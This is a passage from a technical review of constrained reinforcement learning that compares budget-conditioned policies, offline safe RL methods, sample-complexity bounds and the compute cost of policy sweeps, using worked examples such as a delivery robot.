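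CCPO had the smallest violation in four of the five tasks. On Ant-Run, interpolated TRPO's violation was 0.22 and CCPO's was 3.13, though CCPO earned 5% more reward. In each of the other four tasks, at least one baseline earned more reward than CCPO but also exceeded its budgets by more. The higher costs may account for the extra reward, so these results don't show which method was closer to the frontier.

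A second comparison used TRPO specialists trained at six budgets as well as three. Over four tasks, the mean violation was 0.69 for CCPO, 16.72 for three specialists and 12.49 for six. Yao and colleagues conclude that CCPO needs at most half as many training budgets. But the comparison left out Ant-Run, the task where TRPO had done best. Including it would raise CCPO's mean violation to 1.17 and lower that of the three specialists to 13.42. Drone-Run also dominates the averages. Over the other three tasks, doubling the number of specialists did not reduce the violation, which was 6.3 with three and 6.6 with six.

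The baseline did poorly largely because of how it combined the specialists. Averaging two steering commands can produce a third that neither policy would use, as in the earlier example of the parked van. Outside the training range, the baseline extrapolated, so at a budget of 10 it took 1.5 times the output of the specialist for 20 and subtracted half the output of the specialist for 40. On Drone-Run, the TRPO version's violation was 48 over all budgets and 60 over the new ones, which suggests that blending caused much of the violation.

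Drawing one specialist at random at the start of each episode would have been a stronger baseline. If the three specialists spent exactly their budgets, this would meet every budget from 20 to 60 on average, and the specialist for 60 would also satisfy 65 and 70. The specialist for 20 would exceed the two remaining budgets, 10 and 15, by 10 and 5. The mean violation over all 13 budgets would then be 15/13, or about 1.15, which is much closer to CCPO's 0.69. However, real specialists would miss their budgets, and a score based on single episodes would penalise the variation between draws.

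CCPO's reported averages are slightly inconsistent. Its average violation over all 13 budgets should be at least 10/13 of its average over the ten new ones, even if it never exceeded the three training budgets. For Ball-Circle that minimum is 0.64, but the reported figure is 0.59, and two other tasks have the same problem. The discrepancy is much smaller than the differences between methods.

Yao and colleagues also tested CCPO with parts removed. Without the factored value estimates, the mean violation over the five tasks rose from 1.17 to 5.93 and mean reward fell from 573 to 464. Without the step that computes behaviour for new budgets, the violation rose to 1.96 and reward fell to 480. Both parts therefore helped reward, but the factored estimates mattered more for safety.

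### Budgets that shrink as the agent spends

CCPO's policy receives the same budget throughout an episode, however much of it the agent has already used. In the older budgeted Markov decision process, the budget is part of the state and changes as the agent acts. A robot at the depot with 6 units left is in a different state from one there with 1 unit left, so the best action can differ. Solving this enlarged problem once gives a policy for every starting budget.

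Including the remaining budget in the state can make the problem much larger. For example, 1,000 ordinary states and 100 budget levels give 100,000 combined states. When outcomes are random, the agent must also decide how much of its remaining budget to allot to each possible next state, as Threshold UCT does.

### Setting the budget after learning from recorded data

An offline agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Offline methods that adjust a multiplier usually train for one budget, so each new budget requires another training run. Several methods instead leave the choice of budget until deployment.

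*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this with return-conditioned learning. Its method, CDT, uses a transformer, the type of sequence model behind language models. The transformer takes as input the last few states and actions and the remaining reward and cost. At deployment, the user sets the budget and an ambitious reward target, and CDT updates both after each step, as PCN does. *CORMA* (2026) describes the same procedure and extends this line of work to several constraints.

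An ambitious reward target may conflict with the budget. Suppose a user asks the delivery robot for a reward of 12 with a budget of 3. CDT prepares for such requests by relabelling episodes so that, in effect, the cost target takes priority over the reward target. It finds B, the best recorded route within the budget, and adds a copy of B's episode to the data with 4 added to every reward label and 1 to every cost label. The copy starts with the labels 12 and 3, so the network learns to respond to the impossible request by following B.

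Liu, Guo and colleagues tested CDT on five robot tasks with a budget of 10 and three seeds. They scaled reward so that the worst recorded episode scored 0 and the best scored 100.

| Method | Reward | Cost as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83 | 72% |
| CDT without relabelling | 85 | 154% |
| Ordinary decision transformer with a cost target | 86 | 442% |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71 | 39% |

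With the reward target fixed, CDT's realised cost rose with the cost target and stayed below it. An imitation network that received only the cost target adapted fairly well within the range of the data. When the target exceeded the largest cost in the data, the network's cost jumped in one task and its reward dropped in the others.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, which trains several policies on the same data, each with a different balance between reward and cost. The policies share part of their network. In every state, CAPS follows the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the current cost constraint. It can wrap around existing offline algorithms. However, its choices depend on accurate predictions, and each prediction assumes that the agent will keep following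 one policy, although CAPS may switch at the next step.

Constraint-conditioned actor–critic (CCAC), which Guo and colleagues published in 2025, conditions an actor–critic method on the budget. It first trains a generative model on the recorded data, which adds computing time.

### Tracking a safety budget during the episode

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) return to the idea of a changing budget in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. Their method, BCRL, first ignores reward and estimates Q_C(s, a), the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. With a remaining budget of δ, the agent may take only actions for which Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ. It then maximises reward among those actions, with no multiplier.

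The obvious update subtracts each cost from the budget, but this can fail when outcomes are random. In an earlier example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 takes an action that leads equally often to a state where it can avoid all cost or to one with an unavoidable cost of 1. The action itself costs nothing, so simple subtraction leaves 0.5 in both cases, and in the second state no action is permissible. BCRL uses a different update:

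δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ.

Without discounting, the action's minimum expected cost is 0.5. The new budget is therefore 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, which average to the original 0.5. More generally, a step's cost plus the discounted average of the next budget equals the current budget. Brahmanage and Kumar use this to prove that any policy that takes only permitted actions has an expected cost within the original budget, as long as some policy can meet that budget and the minimum costs are exact.

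The rule is stricter than the CMDP requires. With a budget of 3 at the depot, it forbids route C, which costs 6, even as part of a mixture. The robot takes B and earns 8, while R*(3) is 9. Randomness can make the loss larger. In the earlier street example, a robot with a budget of 0.5 can earn 3.5 by taking the main road and driving fast only if the street is clear. Under BCRL's rule, it must drive slowly even on a clear street, because driving fast costs 1 and it has only 0.5 left, so it earns 2.5.

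CDT also selected route B for a budget of 3. A designer can recover the missing mixtures by randomising the budget. Giving the robot a budget of 6 on a quarter of its deliveries and 2 on the rest restores the average reward of 9, if the policy behaves correctly at both budgets.

BCRL learns from recorded data by pairing each step with a random budget large enough to permit the action, computing the next budget, and training an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. Each recorded step can therefore help train the policy for many budgets. Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with the exact linear-programming solution at two budgets in small grid worlds. Both stayed within budget. BCRL earned slightly less reward when movements were noisy, but the gap disappeared as the noise fell.

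### How the offline methods compare

Brahmanage and Kumar also compared the adjustable methods on 38 standard tasks, with three budgets and three seeds for each. The table gives average scaled reward, cost as a fraction of the budget and, in the last column, the number of tasks where average cost was within the budget.

| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within budget |
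|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 34 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 | 22 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 38 |

BCRL was the only method within budget on every task, but it left much of the budget unused, using only 57% on average in Safety Gym. CDT earned more reward there but slightly exceeded the budget, so neither dominates the other on these averages. CDT stayed within budget on all five tasks from its original study, and most of its failures came in Safety Gym. CCAC's results in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, show that a policy can have a low cost and still perform poorly, since CCAC's reward there was below that of the worst recorded episode.

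These scores average over the three budgets, so they cannot show whether cost followed the budget. A policy with costs of 0.4, 0.5 and 2 times its budgets would average 0.97 and count as safe. The results also varied widely between runs. On one task, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 of the budget with a standard deviation of 2.10.

Errors in the estimated minimum costs can also affect results more than the theory suggests. With exact estimates, BCRL's update and simple subtraction are identical in a deterministic task. Brahmanage and Kumar treat MetaDrive as deterministic and report results with subtraction there. On one of its tasks, subtraction scored 0.70 and BCRL's update only 0.38, a difference that probably comes from estimation error.

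### How the data limit the frontier

No offline method can reliably recover a part of the frontier that the data do not cover. If the delivery robot's records contain only routes A and B, it cannot learn from them that route C exists, so it can still earn only 8 at a budget of 6. CDT showed this limit in its tests, where realised cost stopped rising once the target passed the largest cost in the data. Levelling off is safe, but the measured curve flattens because the data are limited, and R*(d) may keep rising.

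The test data were unusually favourable because they covered a wide range of costs and rewards. Liu, Guo and colleagues achieved this by training an agent while gradually raising its cost budget, then thinning out repeated episodes. Records from a fleet of vehicles that always drove with the same caution would cover a much narrower range.

When Liu, Guo and colleagues removed episodes with high reward and a cost over the budget from the training data, ordinary offline algorithms became much safer, because the most rewarding behaviour left in the data was also safe. But a method trained on the reduced data has no examples from the high-cost end of the frontier, so it cannot make good use of a larger budget later.

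Within the range of the data, BCRL can do better than any single recorded episode because it can join the low-cost first half of one delivery to the low-cost second half of another. CDT, like other return-conditioned methods, generally can't do this. Lucky episodes also mislead CDT, so Liu, Guo and colleagues filter out outliers to reduce the problem. They assume that a policy can reproduce every recorded episode and exclude highly random tasks from their analysis.

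Errors in estimated cost are more serious than equal errors in estimated reward. Adding 5 to every reward estimate leaves the best action unchanged, but adding 5 to every cost estimate changes which actions appear to fit the budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues give this as one reason offline multiplier methods tend to be unsafe or too cautious. BCRL has no multiplier, but cost errors can still affect it because it compares an estimated cost with a fixed number.

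Checking the realised cost at each budget requires running new episodes, which may be impossible for the same reason the agent had to learn offline. Brahmanage and Kumar faced this problem with about two years of ship records from the Singapore Strait. They tested the policies in a simulator where the surrounding ships replayed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the agent's ship. The human captains came too close to another vessel in 30% of the test cases. BCRL came too close in 26% and reached its goal in 88%, while CAPS came too close in 23% and reached its goal in 73%.

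## How much more does a whole frontier cost than a single policy?

A sweep's computation grows in proportion to the number of points on the curve. A conditioned policy takes one longer training run, regardless of the number of points. For small models, theorists have proved that learning the whole curve takes little more experience than learning one point, but their results do not extend to neural networks.

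### When one long run beats many short ones

Suppose a designer wants policies for n budgets and trains each with k random seeds, and each run takes t core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). The sweep takes n × k × t core-hours. A conditioned policy with the same number of seeds takes k × T, where T is the length of its longer run. Both need evaluation episodes at every budget, so that expense cancels out, and the conditioned policy takes less computation once

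n > T / t.

Runs in the study by Spoor and colleagues averaged 23 core-hours. At that rate, training a separate policy for each of five budgets, with three seeds each, takes 345 core-hours, or about 22 hours on a 16-core processor. A sweep of 25 weights with ten seeds each takes 5,750 core-hours, or about 15 days on the same processor. If a conditioned policy needs a run four times as long as a policy trained for one budget, three seeds take 276 core-hours. That is less than the 345 core-hours for five separate budgets but more than the 207 for three.

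The designer can't know T/t before training. A network that must learn several gaits will probably need a longer run than one that only has to vary its speed.

Finding a single policy may also take more than one attempt. If a designer tries three budgets before settling on one, with three seeds per budget, the search takes 207 core-hours. A sweep of five budgets would have taken only 138 core-hours more.

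The two approaches also carry different risks. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, all three seeds fail with probability 0.8%. This would lose the whole curve for a conditioned policy but only one point in a sweep of five budgets, although the sweep has about a 4% chance of losing at least one point. If enough processors are free, a sweep's runs can all go in parallel, so the sweep finishes sooner than a conditioned run four times as long as each of them.

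A designer who already has policies specialized for each objective may be able to reuse them to build a frontier. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) trains a specialist for each objective in five simulated robot tasks, then builds a frontier from them with no further environment steps. The extraction still takes computation, which a count of environment steps doesn't include.

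### Several costs at once

A grid grows quickly when a task has several costs, each with its own budget. With five budgets per cost, three seeds and 23 core-hours per run, the totals are:

| Number of costs | Combinations of budgets | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 345 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,725 |
| 3 | 125 | 8,625 |
| 4 | 625 | 43,125 |

Many of these runs would be redundant, because a generous budget for one cost often has no effect once the budget for another is strict. A conditioned policy avoids the grid of runs, but its training must still cover the combinations of budgets, so T/t probably rises too.

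### Exploring once for every weight

Because recorded steps can be reused under any weights, an agent can collect all its data before anyone chooses the weights. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) presents a two-phase method that does this. The agent first explores without weights, receiving a bonus for rarely tried actions instead of a reward, which draws it towards the least familiar parts of the model. It then stops collecting data and, for any weights the user supplies, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded steps and computes a policy.

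Their analysis assumes S states, A actions, episodes of H steps, and m known objectives that lie between 0 and 1 at every step. (A cost c fits this scheme if the designer records 1 − c.) Let ε be the largest loss of score the user will accept. For small ε, the agent needs about

min(m, S) × H³SA / ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the guarantee then holds for all weights at once with high probability. An agent that knows its weights beforehand needs about H²SA/ε². For one reward and one cost, the figure for the whole curve is 2H times as large, or 20 times with ten-step episodes.

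Wu and colleagues also gave a lower bound with the same factor of min(m, S), which would make the dependence on the number of objectives unavoidable. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) identifies a flaw in the proof. When the weights sum to 1, the actions in the supposedly hard example differ in score by at most 2ε/m. With two or more objectives, every action is within ε of the best, so the agent has nothing to learn.

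### From a factor of m to a logarithm

The experience that newer methods need depends much less on the number of objectives. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) considers a fixed list of M known rewards, such as the 25 weighted rewards in a sweep. Learning each one separately takes M times as much experience as learning one. Their agent instead keeps one model of the transitions and samples one reward to pursue in each episode. It keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of its score on every reward, and favours rewards whose estimates are far apart. The number of episodes needed then grows with log M, which is about 3.2 for 25 weights.

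Wang covers every weight between the extremes, but assumes a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state. The agent samples every state–action pair equally often, builds a model from the results, and solves it for whatever weights the user names. With H now standing for 1/(1 − γ), it needs about

min(S, 1 + log m) × SAH³ / ε²

simulated steps, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The number of objectives matters so little because similar weights have similar best scores, so much of the data for one weight also serves its neighbours. The first factor is 1 for a single reward and about 1.7 for one reward and one cost. With four costs it is about 2.6, although the grid in the table above has by then grown 125-fold.

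Two other settings require more experience. In the analysis of *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), preparing for every possible reward function takes S times as much experience as preparing for mixtures of known ones, where S is the number of states. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses Tchebycheff scores, which judge a policy by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome. Its bound for exploring once is H² times its bound for one known preference, where H is the episode length. Based on these bounds, with ten-step episodes, exploring once would need less experience than exploring separately for each preference after about 100 preferences.

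### From weights to budgets

A guarantee for every weight also gives one for every budget, if policies can be mixed. As with a sweep that stops early, an error of ε at weights that sum to 1 becomes an error of up to ε(1 + λ) in J_R − λJ_C. At a budget of d, some mixture of the agent's policies therefore earns at least

min over λ of [h(λ) − ε(1 + λ) + λd] = R*(d − ε) − ε.

For the delivery robot with ε = 0.1, this guarantees a reward of 8.8 at a budget of 3, where the best possible reward is 9. At a budget of 1, it guarantees 4.6, where the best is 5. The loss is larger at the smaller budget because the frontier is steeper there.

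To find the right mixture, the agent needs to know what its policies cost. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021), the agent learns this from a few extra episodes after exploring. It takes a target, such as a reward of at least 7 and a cost of at most 3. In each round, it computes a policy for its current weights from the stored data, runs that policy for one episode, and shifts the weights towards whichever requirement the policy missed. After many rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it computed. A search over the required reward then finds the best attainable value. For the robot, the search might find that 7 is attainable, 9.5 is not and 8.25 is, and so close in on 9.

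Exploration takes about min(m, S) × H⁴SA/ε² episodes when ε is small, and each target takes about H²/ε² more. Exploration doesn't depend on the target, so the designer can reuse the same episodes for every budget. In a model with 100 states, four actions and ten-step episodes, exploration takes roughly 80,000 times as many episodes as one target, so extra budgets add almost nothing to the total. The mixture may exceed its budget by up to ε, and a single policy drawn from it may exceed the budget by much more.

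### Why the bounds do not carry over to deep networks

With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 out of a possible 10, and 95% confidence, Wang's explicit formula gives about 1.7 quadrillion simulated steps for one objective and about 2.1 quadrillion for one reward and one cost. The second objective raises the count by only about 24%. Because the proof uses very generous constants, these guarantees are useful for comparing requirements but not for planning a project, even for small models.

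The bounds count experience but not the computation needed for planning. With a small model already in memory, planning for a new weight means solving that model again. In deep reinforcement learning, finding a good policy for a new weight usually means training a network again, even if all the data are available, so the computation left out of the bounds may be most of the work.

The proofs also require the agent to try each action in each state many times. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its network has to generalise, and an error in one state can affect many others. Miryoosefi and Jin cover infinitely many states, but only if transitions and rewards are exactly linear in features that the designer supplies. With D features, H-step episodes and an error of ε, the agent needs about D³H⁶/ε² episodes. For 100 features, 1,000-step episodes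 and an error of 100 out of 1,000, that is 10²⁰ episodes. The theorem does not cover deep networks, which learn their own features.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) face the same barrier in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. They prove that in finite models, a smoothed Tchebycheff score gives each preference exactly one best outcome, which moves continuously along the frontier as the preference changes, including through the insides of edges, which fixed linear weights don't single out. They then train a single network on this principle, but acknowledge that they have no theory for the network.

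### Benchmarks across families

Without a theory for networks, designers have to rely on experiments, which are most informative when every method gets the same number of environment steps. MORL-Baselines, a library by Felten and colleagues, makes such tests easier by collecting many algorithms that run on a shared set of tasks, MO-Gymnasium. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), which uses the library on discrete tasks, notes that comparisons have been scarce, partly because the field lacked standard software.

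*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) publishes tracked runs from the library. One set compares Pareto Q-learning with three weight-based versions of Q-learning, including one that uses Optimistic Linear Support, on two versions of Deep Sea Treasure and on the fruit tree, for up to 400,000 steps. The runs show which method was ahead at a given step, but these tasks are much simpler than robot control. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) reuses such stored runs as reference results for its own method, which it ran with ten seeds on two tasks. Reusing runs saves computation but limits the comparison to tasks and settings that someone has already run.

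Other studies allow each method a different number of steps. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) counts the steps of all the policies a method trains, which is the right total for a frontier. But it gives every method enough steps to converge and compares the final results. It reports that its own method needed the fewest steps in every task, but this does not show which method would do best if all of them stopped after, say, a million steps.

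Kubo and colleagues report that their method had the best average rank by hypervolume among recent methods on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks, although a rank doesn't show the size of the lead. In the Nile study described earlier, GPI-LS clearly outperformed PCN with the same number of steps.

Methods that train for the same number of steps can take different amounts of time. The PPO runs by Spoor and colleagues processed about 420 steps per core-second. A method that reuses its data heavily might need only a million steps instead of 35 million, but at ten steps per second the run would still take 28 hours. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore timed several methods for 100,000 steps on the same workstation. It describes its own training time as reasonable compared with those of PD-MORL and GPI-LS, and notes that some methods needed more computation.

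Software and hardware can matter more than the choice of family. *MO-Playground* (2026) introduces an algorithm that runs many simulations in parallel on a GPU. It reports training 26 to 271 times faster than CPU methods and up to 19 times faster than other GPU methods, with larger hypervolumes. A 26-fold speedup would cut a three-day run to under three hours. A designer who can speed up specialist training this much may have little reason to use a conditioned policy.

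None of these benchmarks tests whether a policy keeps a safety cost within a budget. The safety studies described in earlier sections do, but none of them compared sweeps with weight-conditioned, return-conditioned and budget-conditioned policies on the same task for the same number of steps, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

### Checking a conditioned policy with a few specialists

Since published results can't settle the choice, a designer can measure how much worse the conditioned policy performs than specialists on the task at hand. The designer trains the conditioned policy, runs it on new episodes at every budget of interest, and then trains specialists at about three of those budgets for comparison. The specialists should use the same learning algorithm and number of seeds as the conditioned policy, and get as much tuning.

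At least one of those budgets should lie on the steepest stretch of the frontier, where a small error in cost corresponds to a large difference in reward. Because the true frontier is concave, this stretch is at the strictest budgets any policy can meet, though the conditioned policy's own curve may show it elsewhere. Another check should be among the loosest budgets, where the best behaviour may be quite different. The Minitaur's conditioned policy, for example, came close to the specialist at the lowest speed but fell far behind at the highest, so a check at low speed alone would have missed most of the shortfall.

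The designer should compare rewards at the same realised cost. Suppose the delivery robot gives these results, with cost before reward:

| Budget | Specialist | Conditioned policy | Realised cost minus budget | Reward gap at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 / 4.9 | 1.2 / 5.0 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 / 7.9 | 1.9 / 7.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 / 10.8 | 4.8 / 10.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 1, the conditioned policy earns 0.1 more reward than the specialist but exceeds the budget by 0.2. Mixing the specialists for budgets 1 and 2 to reach the same cost of 1.2 gives a reward of 5.5, which is 0.5 more than the conditioned policy earns. At a budget of 5, the conditioned policy earns 0.3 less than the specialist, mostly because it incurs less cost, and the gap at equal cost is only 0.1. The designer should report both the cost difference and the reward gap.

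Gaps this small may be noise, especially with only three seeds. The report should therefore include the uncertainty of each gap, and the designer should add seeds where the decision depends on the gap.

With three seeds, specialists at three budgets take 207 core-hours. The break-even rule then becomes

n > T / t + number of budgets checked.

If the conditioned run is four times as long as a specialist's, training the conditioned policy and checking it saves compute only beyond seven budgets, instead of four. For 13 budgets, the policy and its checks take 483 core-hours, compared with 897 for a full sweep. The specialists trained as checks also improve the final curve, because the designer can use them wherever they beat the conditioned policy.

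If the conditioned policy matches the specialists, this is evidence that using one network for many budgets lost little at the budgets tested. The rewards of both could still be well below R*(d), since they were trained with the same algorithm. Training one more specialist with a different algorithm, at the budget the designer most expects to use, would help reveal this shortfall.
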